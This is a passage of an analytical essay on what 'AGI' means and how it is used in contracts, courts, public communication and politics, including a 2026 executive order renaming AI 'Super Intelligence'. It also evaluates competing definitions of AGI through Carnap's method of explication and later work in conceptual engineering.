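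The Musk trial shows that courts can sometimes avoid having to define AGI. Musk argued that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, in part by betraying its mission, which mentions AGI. The Information reported that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the jury it wasn't a technical case and barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI. The question was whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Jurors could consider whether a charity had turned into a business without knowing what counts as AGI, just as they could decide whether someone had embezzled from a cancer research fund without knowing what would count as a cure.

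Microsoft and OpenAI no longer have that problem, because anyone can apply their new terms by checking the date. But the terms no longer serve the clause's original purpose. If a system that everyone accepted as AGI arrived in 2029, Microsoft would keep its licence for three more years, and OpenAI would go on paying until the end of 2030 or until it reached the cap.

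## What the word does in public communication

Microsoft and OpenAI could replace "AGI" with fixed dates because they were writing a contract. People who read in the news that AGI has arrived usually get no definition, so they have to work out what has happened from the word itself, who is using it and whatever they have already heard about thinking machines.

The word "AGI" doesn't help the public much. To millions of Americans, it means adjusted gross income, a line on their tax return. Spelling it out may make the technology sound modest, since general knowledge is ordinary knowledge and a general store sells a bit of everything. People have to learn elsewhere, such as from films or company announcements, that the term can refer to a machine able to do nearly everything a person can, so what they understand by it depends on which of these they have seen.

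People understand even the term "AI" differently. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) reports a survey in which members of the US public wrote their own definitions of it. Older participants and those who knew more about AI preferred adjectives such as "artificial" and "fast", while younger participants and those who knew less preferred "smart" and "intelligent". People who think of AI as fast may well interpret the news that AGI has arrived differently from people who think of it as smart.

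That is a guess, because no published experiment seems to have described the same system as "AI" to some people and as "AGI" or "superintelligence" to others, then compared what they believed about it. The closest studies test other words.

### One system, ten names

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested labels most directly. They compared ten terms that researchers had used for software that makes or supports decisions, including "algorithm", "computer program", "artificial intelligence", "robot" and "sophisticated statistical model". In the first experiment, 397 participants rated how complex, familiar, controllable and humanlike a system seemed. Different participants saw different terms for the system, with no explanation of how it worked. They also judged whether a system or a human would do better at tasks such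 as diagnosing illness and predicting whether a criminal would reoffend.

The second experiment, with 622 participants, reused short stories from an earlier study by Min Kyung Lee, in which an "algorithm" assigned work, drew up schedules, hired people or evaluated them. Lee had found that people trusted the algorithm less than a human manager for hiring and evaluation, but about as much for the two more mechanical tasks. Langer and colleagues varied the word used for the system.

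Across the two experiments, the word used for the system affected how people perceived it, such as how complex it seemed, and how much they trusted it. Langer and colleagues point out that two studies of the same technology could therefore get different results just because the researchers called it different things. A company could also choose a term to win trust.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, found that describing AI in humanlike language had almost no effect on readers' perceptions of it. They recruited Americans online between January and May 2026 and analysed 815 responses. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles, either about language models or about systems that recommend films and products. Each packet had two versions. The humanlike version of the language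 model packet, for example, said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes, including who is responsible when AI does harm and whether AI will replace doctors. With both technologies combined, the data favoured no effect of humanlike wording on 12 of them and were inconclusive on the other. A fifth group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophic harm from AI and became more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and about safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if their view of AI's effect on society had changed than if it hadn't, and 37 times more likely if their view of safety testing had changed. But there was moderate evidence that their views on machines replacing human workers had stayed the same.

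These results are compatible. Many of Langer's participants had almost no information except the label, and Langer and colleagues expected labels to matter most in such conditions. Hou's participants had several pages of information, and only its style varied. A person who sees a headline about AGI is more like Langer's participants, while a person who uses the model at work every day is more like Hou's. Hou and colleagues also warn that they could have missed small effects or effects that build up over a long time. People usually encounter a word like "AGI" in passing, over years, so it could have effects of this kind.

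An experiment on "AGI" could combine the two designs. Some people would read that a company had released a new AI, and others that it had released AGI. Half of each group would also learn what the system can do and how often it fails. If the label changed beliefs only among people who weren't given this information, they would be using the word as a substitute for it.

### Effects apart from meaning

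Langer's results could arise in two ways. "Robot" usually means a machine with a body, so people may find a robot easier to picture than an algorithm because they understand the word. But words can also influence people in ways that don't depend on their meaning, which the philosopher Herman Cappelen calls lexical effects in *Fixing Language* (2018). For example, parents argue about a baby's name and companies spend heavily on brand names, although the baby and the product would be the same under any other name.

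Cappelen thinks lexical effects matter to anyone who wants to change what a word means, because keeping the word keeps the effects. For example, from 2005 same-sex couples in Britain could enter civil partnerships, which gave them nearly all the legal rights of marriage, but many kept campaigning for the word "marriage" because they wanted the standing that came with it. With a word that old, though, it is hard to separate the meaning from the other effects.

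You can look for a lexical effect by replacing the word with a phrase that means about the same. Instead of calling people "AGI-pilled", you could say that they expect AI to become extremely capable soon. You would lose the joke about the red pill in *The Matrix*, which lets the hero see the world as it really is, and the sign that you belong to a particular crowd. Among AI researchers in San Francisco, calling a colleague AGI-pilled can be a compliment. A minister who was told that her new adviser was AGI-pilled might wonder whether he had joined a cult. The longer phrase would have told her the same thing about his expectations, and she would probably have thought better of him.

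Sam Altman's use of "AGI" shows why a word can stay in use despite complaints about its meaning. In August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5, he told CNBC that AGI is "not a super useful term" because people and companies define it differently. A year later he was predicting when OpenAI would have a system he would call AGI. He may have changed his mind, or he may just have been answering the question people kept asking. But he could also consistently think that the word is useless for describing a model and useful for other purposes. An engineer learns hardly anything about GPT-5 from it, but a recruit may be more eager to help build AGI than a somewhat better language model. Dismissing the term can also be convenient for a company whose newest model is clearly not what most people imagine when they hear "AGI".

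### Changing the word and keeping the definition

Donald Trump's Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026 is an unusually clear case of a government changing a word while officially keeping its definition. According to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. They don't have to rewrite older documents, and the order doesn't change the wording of statutes. For now, the new term covers whatever an existing federal law counts as artificial intelligence, which is roughly any machine-based system that pursues human-set objectives by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its surroundings.

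A spam filter meets this definition, since it predicts which messages are junk, so federal agencies must now call it super intelligence.

Trump openly chose the word for its associations. Earlier in the year he had asked his followers to vote on new names for AI, and according to Hindustan Times' *‘Superior’ or ‘Extreme Intelligence’?*, he dropped "Supreme Intelligence" because its "relationship to the Supreme Court" was losing it votes. In a speech to the United Nations on 22 September, MeriTalk reported, he complained that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". "Artificial" can suggest that, as in "artificial flowers", but artificial light is real light that people have made, and "artificial intelligence" can be read the same way.

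Hindustan Times described the change as an attempt to improve public opinion of AI. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI and 73% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. People were worried about electricity prices and jobs, which a new name would not change. The experiments suggest that the order could affect people who know little about AI more than people who already have a complaint about it, but nobody seems to have tested this.

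The new term could also make people more nervous. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explained that in the AI field, superintelligence means a theoretical stage after AGI at which machines surpass humans in every domain. On 23 September, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that two progressive members of Congress wanted to ban it. Six days later, the administration launched America.gov, a website that uses models from Google and xAI to answer questions about government services, and the White House used its new term to describe the site. A person who saw both stories could reasonably conclude that the government was about to renew passports using the technology that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban.

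A bill can define its own terms, so the two uses needn't clash in law. But hardly anyone looks up a legal definition before reacting to a headline. For most readers "super intelligence" still means something like an intelligence greater than ours, whatever the statute covers. Part of the order's effect on them would therefore come from the words' ordinary meaning, which the order didn't change, and only the rest would be a lexical effect in Cappelen's sense. Whether anyone can deliberately change the meaning of such a word is a separate problem, and agencies following instructions are only a small share of its users.

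Lawyers expected few immediate consequences. The law firm Arnold & Porter noted in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order changes no statute, imposes no obligations on private companies and carries no penalties. It still advised companies to watch their wording when they write to federal agencies, because the order also commits the executive branch not to "acknowledge" the old terms. Jennifer Dickey, a lawyer who advises on AI, pointed out in *AI by any other name?* (2026) that organisations will have to work with two sets of terms, which may not always cover the same systems. A firm might call its recruitment software SI when writing to a federal agency and AI when writing to a state regulator, and then have to show that both terms referred to the same product.

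The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to send him draft legislation defining "Super Intelligence" in a way that reflects the abilities of today's most advanced systems. The adviser had to consider whether the draft should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of AI. Only Congress can change that definition, and a change could affect which products existing laws cover. If Congress restricted "Super Intelligence" to the most advanced systems while agencies still had to avoid "AI", officials would have no approved name for spam filters or recruitment software.

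The draft was due on 28 November. No text seems to have become public by early December, but as Arnold & Porter pointed out, the order doesn't say whether the proposal will be published, so Trump may have received it on time.

In a post that day, Trump criticised a Fox News host for saying "artificial intelligence" and announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, would soon make his term, "super intelligence", mandatory, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reported that the commission could issue guidance or question companies about their filings, but would probably need a formal rule to bind them. The commission might then be sued for compelling speech. In 2015 a federal appeals court limited its power to make companies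 use particular wording, according to 72news' *Трамп решил сделать термин «суперинтеллект» обязательным* (2026), a Russian news report that draws on The Atlantic.

### What the new word says about the speaker

Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, answered Trump's order within a day with his own, which requires state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" unless the law says otherwise. The order, which Hindustan Times printed in *California Governor Gavin Newsom keeps ‘artificial intelligence’ name unchanged*, says that terminology "can have significance", but claims that renaming something can't distract "a person of normal intelligence" from the government's failure to deal with its risks.

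If Newsom was right about that, his order was hardly needed, since his agencies were already using the old term. There were still practical reasons to keep the term. Mondaq (2026) warned that federal wording could diverge from state laws and international standards, making it harder for companies to follow them all. But Newsom was evidently also enjoying the argument, since he announced the order on X with the words "You're welcome, America".

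Whatever effect the new term has on beliefs about machines, it now signals the speaker's political allegiance. On 8 October Trump wrote that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". 72news describes a lawyer who said "artificial intelligence" at his Senate confirmation hearing for a seat on the Securities and Exchange Commission and then corrected himself. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* reports that the former Republican congressman Adam Kinzinger said he would "immediately disregard" anything said by a person who backed the new phrase.

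This effect is purely lexical. Kinzinger and the lawyer could have agreed entirely about what the technology is and what the order's definition covers, and the choice of word would still have mattered to both. "AGI" has a weaker effect of the same kind. A scientist who says in an interview that AGI is near may put off some listeners and win over others before she has explained what she expects, because they associate the word with people they distrust or admire.

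The signal also makes the new word less useful as a description. If some officials write "super intelligence" because they are impressed by a system and others because they are afraid of their boss, a reader can't tell from the word what any of them thinks of the system.

### Does a loose word warn people?

Supporters of using "AGI" freely in public can argue that it works like a fire alarm, which is useful even though it doesn't describe the fire. Most people will never follow benchmark scores, but they may notice a short, strange word that keeps appearing in the news, and some will find out what is happening. If machines might soon do most office work, it is better for workers and voters to get a vague warning early than to wait for an exact one, because retraining and legislation take years.

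This comparison is flawed because everybody knows what to do when a fire alarm rings, but people may respond to "AGI" in very different ways. Suppose that a translator, a retired engineer and a saver all read that AGI is three years away. The translator thinks of her job and starts a nursing course. The engineer thinks of *The Terminator* and writes to his senator to demand a ban. The saver thinks of Nvidia and buys shares. If the forecaster only meant that a model would pass professional examinations in most subjects, perhaps none of them has good reason for their response. All three are more alert than before, but to different things, and none of them knows that the others understood the forecast differently.

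Using "AGI" loosely can also make later warnings less effective. If a company announces that AGI has arrived and daily life goes on as before, people who expected immediate upheaval may decide that AGI was never much to worry about. They could then ignore a later warning about a far more capable system that is also called AGI.

How much these drawbacks matter depends on whether a word as vague as "AGI" is needed to get people's attention. Americans in the Quinnipiac poll were already wary of AI, and the complaints that Hindustan Times lists are about electricity bills and jobs, which people can discuss without mentioning AGI. In Hou's experiment, the articles that changed people's views named the danger. One passage compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imprecise, but it makes clear what sort of thing to fear. A warning can apparently be vivid without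 the word "AGI", which doesn't identify the danger.

The experiment can't settle the matter, because Hou and colleagues paid their participants to read several pages. A defender of "AGI" could plausibly say that the word's purpose is to get people to start reading, but nobody has measured whether it does.

People can misunderstand a term even when it is precisely defined. American forecasters rate hurricanes from Category 1 to Category 5 by wind speed alone. Hurricane Florence was only a Category 1 storm when it reached North Carolina in 2018, but it brought record floods. Anyone who took the category as a measure of overall danger was misled. Forecasters therefore also tell people how much rain and flooding to expect.

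Journalists could do the same with "AGI". "OpenAI's president says his company has achieved AGI" leaves readers to imagine for themselves what he has achieved. If the president confirmed that this was what he meant, a reporter could instead write "OpenAI's president says his company has achieved AGI, by which he means a system that can do much of an office worker's job at a computer". That sentence would alarm the translator just as much, but the retired engineer rather less.

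## Revising the concept: what a better definition would have to do

A reporter can report what Greg Brockman means by AGI, but anyone who wants to know whether he is right must also decide whether his meaning is a good one. Philosophers have developed ways of judging proposed meanings, and they agree that a meaning can only be good for a particular purpose. For example, a definition of AGI that guides a laboratory's research well could be useless in a contract.

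### Fish without whales

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the procedure explication. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), his fullest account of it, he described it as replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one. His standard example is "fish". The everyday concept used to include whales. Zoologists needed a narrower one, which Carnap called *piscis* and which covers, roughly, cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water. It excluded whales, even though they had been clear cases of fish. Zoologists accepted this because whales breathe air, are warm-blooded and suckle their young, so very little of what they learned about cod was also true of whales.

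As Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, describes the procedure, you begin by clarifying the old concept with examples, and if the word has several meanings, you choose one. Then you state rules for using the new concept. Carnap gave four criteria for judging the result:

- Similarity: people can use the new concept in place of the old one where it matters, though some cases may change sides.
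- Exactness: the new rules are clearer than the old ones.
- Fruitfulness: the new concept lets people state more general truths, or connects to theories that already work.
- Simplicity: if two candidates do about equally well on everything else, take the simpler one.

The criteria are all matters of degree, and they can conflict. Zoologists gave up some similarity for a lot of fruitfulness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* stresses that no replacement is the correct one, and that several can coexist for different purposes. Even *piscis* was fruitful only for a certain kind of biology. Many biologists now classify animals strictly by descent, and they don't consider fish a proper group because a lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a salmon. The category is still very useful to fisheries inspectors.

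Choosing one meaning at the start is easy to skip, and Carnap's own work on the word "confirm" shows what happens then. Suppose that a screening test raises the chance that a patient has a rare disease from 1% to 15%. The test has confirmed the diagnosis if that means making it likelier, but not if it means making it likely. Evidence E confirms a hypothesis H in the weaker sense if

P(H | E) > P(H),

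and in the stronger sense if P(H | E) is above some threshold, such as 0.9. The philosopher Carl Hempel had shown that a few apparent truisms about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other statement. Carnap's diagnosis was that some of the truisms hold for one sense and some for the other. He admitted that he had sometimes confused the two himself.

Truisms about AGI can also combine into an unsupported claim. People say that AGI will be able to do most jobs, and Nvidia's standard implies that a system with top scores in professional examinations is AGI. Each statement is true under someone's definition of AGI, but together they imply that a system with top examination scores can do most jobs, which nobody has shown.

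Carnap was mainly interested in concepts for use in theories. Sally Haslanger, a philosopher at MIT, asked a broader question in a 2000 paper about gender and race: what is the point of having these concepts, and which concepts would serve it best? Her own purpose was to fight injustice, so she proposed, roughly, that women are the people whom society subordinates because it regards their bodies as female. Critics objected that a woman whom nobody subordinated would then not be a woman. Haslanger accepted this consequence because she wanted the concept to pick out an injustice, not to match everyday usage.

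Haslanger's question, what we want a concept for, is awkward to ask about AGI because people want the concept for different things. An engineer may want a goal to build towards, an investor may want to know when a bet has paid off, and a translator may want to know whether to retrain. Haslanger had a definite purpose, so her critics could argue with it. People who propose definitions of AGI often leave their purpose unstated, then criticise other definitions for not serving it.

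### Three revisions and a referee

One obvious purpose of a better definition, and the one that mattered in September 2026, is to decide whether a particular system is AGI in a way that Brockman and ARC Prize would both have to accept. We can call this the referee's purpose and judge three of the best-known revisions against it.

Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, borrows Carnap's criteria to define intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". "Insufficient" means that the system has limited computing power, that new tasks with deadlines can arrive at any moment, and that it can't refuse a task because of its content. The system adapts if it uses its past experience to cope, even when the attempt fails. For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, such as a pocket calculator's. He built his reasoning program, NARS, on this definition.

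*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), a preprint by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces the single threshold with a grid. One axis grades performance, and the other separates narrow systems from general ones. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise the grades in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a general system is "Competent" if it matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, "Expert" at the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is Virtuoso but narrow. The chatbots of about 2024 were general but only "Emerging", one grade below Competent. A companion scale grades autonomy separately, so a system can be very capable and still work only under supervision.

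The third revision is the score out of 100 that Hendrycks and colleagues devised, which measures a system against a well-educated adult.

To check for similarity, Wang suggests that a definition of intelligence is unacceptable if it doesn't apply to a normal human being. His own definition passes easily. It also applies to dogs, since he treats intelligence as a matter of degree, and it sets no human level at which a machine would become AGI. It could apply to a system that had learned almost nothing yet, but not to a program that could no longer learn, even if it excelled at every task its makers had prepared it for. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to Wang, argues that success at tasks should count for a little more, because that is how we talk about clever animals and human experts. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, objects that Wang has defined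 only intelligence, not artificial intelligence.

The other two definitions have trouble with the same check. If the tasks include professional ones, a typical carpenter won't match the median translator, accountant and chemist at their own work, so he isn't a Competent general intelligence and, taken literally, neither is anyone else. The score out of 100 has a milder version of the problem. Suppose that "a well-educated adult" means someone at the median for each of the ten abilities. If the abilities were independent, only one well-educated adult in 1,024 would reach the median on all ten. Abilities are correlated, which improves the odds, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed bell curves, the figure would be only one in eleven. Hendrycks and colleagues can avoid this by setting each bar well below the median, and several of their sample questions do look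 easy. But then the definition depends on where they set the bars.

The score out of 100 is the most exact of these definitions. Psychologists fixed its list of abilities before anyone wanted to apply it to a chatbot, and it compares systems with a fairly specific kind of person. The grid's levels depend heavily on the meaning of "most". A system could score above the 90th percentile on six tasks out of ten, at about the 55th on two more, at the 30th on one and at the 5th on the last. It would be an Expert if "most" means six tasks, Competent if it means seven or eight, and only Emerging if it means nine. DeepMind's own later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), says that existing efforts fail to cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Wang specifies exactly the conditions in which a system has to work, but he offers no way to measure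 how well it adapts, and two referees could easily disagree about whether Astra's note-taking during a game counts as adapting.

A fruitful definition would let us predict what a system can do from how the definition classifies it. If a system scored 100, we could expect it both to draft a contract and to remember yesterday's meeting, provided that the questions test what they seem to test. A grade on the grid supports fewer predictions, because a system can be Competent on most tasks and hopeless at the rest, and the grade doesn't show which. Wang's definition has many implications for how to design a machine but hardly any for what the finished machine can do.

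Wang's definition is easily the simplest. But Carnap used simplicity only to choose between candidates that were about equally good in other respects, so it can't make up for the fact that the referee can't reach a verdict using Wang's definition. For this purpose, the Hendrycks score ranks first, DeepMind's grid second and Wang's definition third.

### A different purpose, a different winner

Wang wants a definition to guide research, not to settle whether a system qualifies as AGI. He distinguishes a dictionary definition, which describes how people use a word, from a working definition, which sets out what a researcher is trying to build. He thinks researchers have been working on at least five different things under the name AI: copying the brain's structure, copying human behaviour, solving hard problems, reproducing separate mental functions such as planning, and finding a principle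 behind all of them. He says that progress on one needn't be progress on another, though many of his colleagues assume that they all lead to the same result.

Wang's definition guides a research programme much better than its rivals do. A laboratory that adopted the ten abilities could set up ten teams, and Wang warns that components developed separately, on different assumptions, are very hard to join together. His own definition rules out some designs. A system that must accept any task at any time can't rely on having a ready-made procedure for each kind of problem, so NARS assembles its procedures from small general steps as it goes. It is unclear whether this approach is the right one, because conventionally trained large neural networks have so far done much more of what most people want from AI than NARS has.

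For a buyer who wants to compare products, DeepMind's grid probably works best. The company's researchers hoped it would give people a common language, as the levels of driving automation do, and "general, Competent, needs supervision" is a useful label even though it leaves out a lot. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's criticism that the grid treats generality as all or nothing. They propose five degrees of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered, which would make the label more informative.

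People who want an early warning need a different kind of definition, one that accepts some false alarms to avoid missing real dangers. Under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, a system with no lasting memory can never be AGI, but such a system could still do a great deal of harm in an afternoon. The grid is better for this purpose because it has levels below the human level and grades autonomy separately.

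| Purpose | Criterion that matters most | Best of the three | Worst of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refereeing a claim that AGI has arrived | Exactness | Hendrycks and colleagues | Wang |
| Guiding one team's research | Fruitfulness | Wang | DeepMind's grid |
| Comparing products | Simplicity, with enough detail | DeepMind's grid | Wang |
| Early warning | Fruitfulness: predicting harm | DeepMind's grid | Wang |

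These rankings are judgments, and someone could reasonably swap a few places. Wang says that the final choice is a weighted sum of the four criteria, and that each researcher sets the weights subjectively. But only very odd weights would make one definition the best in every row.

### Scoring the definitions

In a June 2026 preprint, Aguilera Briones tries to make this kind of judgment systematic. He chose the referee's purpose, which he calls adjudication, and says that other purposes would need other weights. He notes that people who want a shared vocabulary can tolerate vagueness and people who want an early warning can tolerate false alarms, but a referee can tolerate neither.

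He grouped definitions into five families by what they count as achieving AGI, then rated one example from each family high, partial or low on five criteria, which he connects to Carnap's. Breadth and a clear human comparison keep the new concept similar to the old one. A definite test, a clear comparison and a stated position on autonomy make it exact. Stability over time makes it fruitful for a referee, who needs this year's verdict to mean the same as last year's.

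| Family and example | Definite test | Breadth required | Position on autonomy | Clear comparison | Stable over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance: beats people at many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic: OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Grid: Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Psychological: Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
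| Learning efficiency: Chollet | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

He refuses to add up the marks, because a total would hide the disagreements he wants to expose. No family gets a high mark for stability. Chollet's organisation, for example, announced and justified its move to a second version of its puzzles, but the new puzzles were much harder, so nobody could directly compare scores on the two versions.

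He tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It passed only under the performance family, which has the weakest marks in the table. The most useful part is his explanation of how the claim persuades people. "A well-educated adult" sounds like the demanding standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires a system to match the adult across the whole range of abilities. But the claim only requires the system to outperform the adult on some tasks, which the person making the claim can choose, so listeners think the system has met a harder standard than the one applied.

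A defender could reply that the hard standard is too demanding, since no employer asks for an adult's whole range of abilities. Aguilera Briones thinks this is a legitimate argument for another definition, and that its supporters should make it openly.

The preprint has serious limits, most of which it lists. One person selected the definitions, wrote the criteria and the claim, and gave the marks. No one else has applied his rules to see whether they would get the same marks, and the only regrouping of the definitions he tried was one he had devised. The marks for the performance family are the least secure. The other four rows assess published definitions, but he assembled this one from common phrases, so its low marks partly reflect his own wording. A supporter could write a much tighter version, for example that a system is AGI if it matches the median professional on a fixed set of GDPval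 assignments when prompted by a user. That version would deserve high marks for its test, its comparison and its position on autonomy, and would fall short mainly on breadth. So the preprint shows that a loose claim of arrival depends on an unstated choice, but not that every performance-based claim must be loose.

Alongside the marks, he audits who controls each definition. He asks who wrote it, who gains from a verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, whether anyone can appeal and who may change the rules. OpenAI wrote its charter and gains from the verdict, and the charter names no one to certify that a system qualifies. DeepMind's staff both wrote the grid and placed existing models on it. Hendrycks and colleagues are a mixed group who took their theory from independent psychologists, but they do their own testing. ARC Prize discloses its incentives and tests systems in a public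 competition, though it also designs the puzzles.

None of this makes a definition false, as Aguilera Briones says. A shoe company might make an excellent ruler, but if it also measured its own shoes and could change the length of a centimetre, its customers would want somebody else to check. He studies how countries such as Mexico depend on foreign technology, and he worries about governments that have to regulate with definitions they didn't write and can't revise. He doesn't want every country to write its own. A government could adopt a foreign definition and still keep enough expertise to dispute it, and keeping that expertise costs far less than building data centres. He admits that his career would benefit if governments took this advice.

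### Does a new definition change the subject?

The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected to Carnap in 1963 that explication doesn't solve a philosophical problem but "change[s] the subject". Someone who wonders whether we have free will gets no help from a precise new concept that happens to carry the same name. Applied to AGI, the objection runs:

1. People who ask whether AGI has arrived are using the concept they already have.
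2. A revised definition gives the word a different concept.
3. So a verdict under the revised definition answers a different question from the one people asked.

Carnap replied that many philosophical problems come from the vagueness and ambiguity of ordinary language, so when a clearer concept makes such a problem disappear, we lose only a confusion. This is partly right about AGI. Once we know how Astra did on every test, with and without its memory features, asking whether it is really AGI may add nothing. But the translator who asks whether AGI has arrived because she is afraid for her job isn't confused, and she can't tell from a score of 63 whether that job is at risk.

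Herman Cappelen gives a better reply in *Fixing Language*. He argues that a word's meaning can change without changing the topic, because topics are broader than meanings. The word "atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", and chemists long treated atoms as indivisible. When physicists split one, nobody said they had changed the topic. They gave up the belief that atoms were indivisible but kept what chemists mainly wanted from the concept, the smallest amount of an element that is still that element. So step 3 doesn't follow from step 2, because we can still answer the question with a somewhat different concept.

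How far a revised definition can depart from the old one depends on why people asked the original question. A rough test is whether someone who asked it would feel able to stop asking once they understood the answer to the new one. The score out of 100 passes for a person who wonders whether machines now have the range of a human mind. It fails for the translator, who needs to know what employers can do with the machine and what it costs. The $100 billion profit criterion that OpenAI and Microsoft adopted in 2023 fails for nearly everybody and changes the subject, since a company could earn that much from a chatbot that did one thing very well.

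### Nobody owns the word

Cappelen also raises what he considers a much harder problem. A word's meaning in a public language depends on how a great many people have used it over a long time and partly, as with "water", on what their surroundings contained. Authors don't control these things, so they can't change what "AGI" means by publishing a definition. Cappelen concludes that conceptual engineers mostly don't understand the process they are trying to steer, though he expects them to keep trying and thinks they should.

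The philosopher Max Deutsch turned this into a dilemma. Conceptual engineers can easily announce what they themselves will mean by a word, but that doesn't change what other speakers mean by it. If they want to change what the word means in English, he argues, they have no method for doing so.

Getting a small group to adopt a definition is the easy half of the dilemma, but it is more valuable than it sounds. Carnap needed zoologists to use *piscis* in zoology, even if fishmongers never adopted it, and a few hundred people who read the same journals can agree on a term. Similarly, entrants in ARC Prize's competition accept its rules when they enter, and two companies can write whatever definition they like into a contract.

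Steffen Koch has argued that groups can have slow, collective control over meanings even though no individual controls them directly. Whales are a good example. The naturalist Carl Linnaeus classed them with the mammals in 1758. Sixty years later, a New York jury had to decide whether an inspector of fish oil could charge for inspecting whale oil. A leading naturalist testified that a whale was no more a fish than a man was, but the jury sided with the inspector. Today even young children know that whales aren't fish. Textbooks and teachers changed the meaning of "fish" over several generations, though no single person or school controlled it.

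An official body can speed up the revision of a concept. In 2005 astronomers announced the discovery of an icy object, now called Eris, that they took to be larger than Pluto. The International Astronomical Union had different committees for naming planets and smaller bodies, so it couldn't name Eris until it had decided whether Eris was a planet. In August 2006 its members voted that a planet of the solar system must orbit the Sun, have enough gravity to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto crosses a region full of similar icy objects, so it no longer counted as a planet.

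The International Astronomical Union's 2006 redefinition of "planet" does fairly well by Carnap's criteria. It kept eight of the nine planets and marked a real difference between bodies that dominate their orbits and bodies that don't. But it wasn't very exact about what counts as having "cleared" an orbit, and because it mentions the Sun, it doesn't cover the thousands of planets that orbit other stars. Only 424 of the union's roughly ten thousand members voted. Alan Stern, who led NASA's mission to Pluto, rejected the result, and a number of planetary scientists still call any sufficiently large round body a planet. In 2007 the New Mexico legislature resolved that Pluto would be a planet whenever it passed over the state. Even so, textbooks around the world adopted the new definition within a few years.

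AGI has no body like the International Astronomical Union, which defined "planet" for astronomers. When the AGI Society examined the September claims, it could only report that no generally accepted test exists. ARC Prize can set rules only for its own puzzles. A president can order officials to use a new word, as in Executive Order 14434, but that doesn't settle what anyone else means by it. The panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on in 2025 would have had authority over only those two companies.

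Setting up a body to define AGI, as the International Astronomical Union defined "planet", wouldn't be enough, because the union had advantages that a new body would lack. Astronomers already relied on its names and needed a decision to get on with their work. Its voters had no financial stake in whether Pluto counted as a planet. They also already agreed that Jupiter and Mars were planets, so they disagreed only about borderline cases, whereas humans are the only undisputed example of general intelligence. A committee on AGI would probably have to include people from AI companies, because they know the systems best, and it would be deciding something worth billions to their employers.

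Even a respected standard doesn't stop a company from using a looser term. The driving levels that DeepMind's researchers used as their template come from SAE International, an engineering association, and regulators and carmakers often refer to them. Yet for years Tesla sold a Level 2 system, which the driver must supervise at all times, under the name "Full Self-Driving".

Astronomers once revised "planet" without a vote. When Giuseppe Piazzi discovered Ceres between Mars and Jupiter in 1801, they counted it as a planet, and did the same with the next few objects found nearby. By the early 1850s, about fifty years later, there were more than a dozen of these objects. The old usage had become a nuisance to astronomers, so they began to number the objects separately as asteroids. "AGI" could change in the same way if engineers and buyers had to deal with a dozen systems that were all called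 AGI but had little else in common.

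## Dropping the concept: the argument and the replies

Some people think "AGI" is already as much of a nuisance as the old use of "planet" became, and that we should stop using it. Toner wants people to name specific milestones instead. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, wants scientists to treat "general intelligence" as chemists treat a discredited substance. Their reasons differ, but they fit into one argument:

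1. People who use "AGI" share no common meaning.
2. Because they all use the same word, they often don't notice this, and the misunderstanding does harm.
3. For each job that the word does, there is a better term.
4. The benefits that remain don't outweigh the harm.
5. So people should stop using "AGI".

The conclusion that we should drop "AGI" is only about the word, so someone can accept it and still expect machines to do everything people do within five years, or hope that nobody ever builds such machines.

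### Words that people have given up

Under cross-examination in 1895, Oscar Wilde wouldn't say whether a certain short story was blasphemous. He called it disgusting and horrible, and when the barrister pressed him, he replied that "blasphemous" was "not a word of mine". Cappelen (2023), in *The Concept of Democracy*, uses this exchange to introduce what he calls abandonment, which is when people stop using a word and the concept that goes with it. He wants political thinkers to do this with "democracy". He thinks the case for dropping a word is strongest when four things are true:

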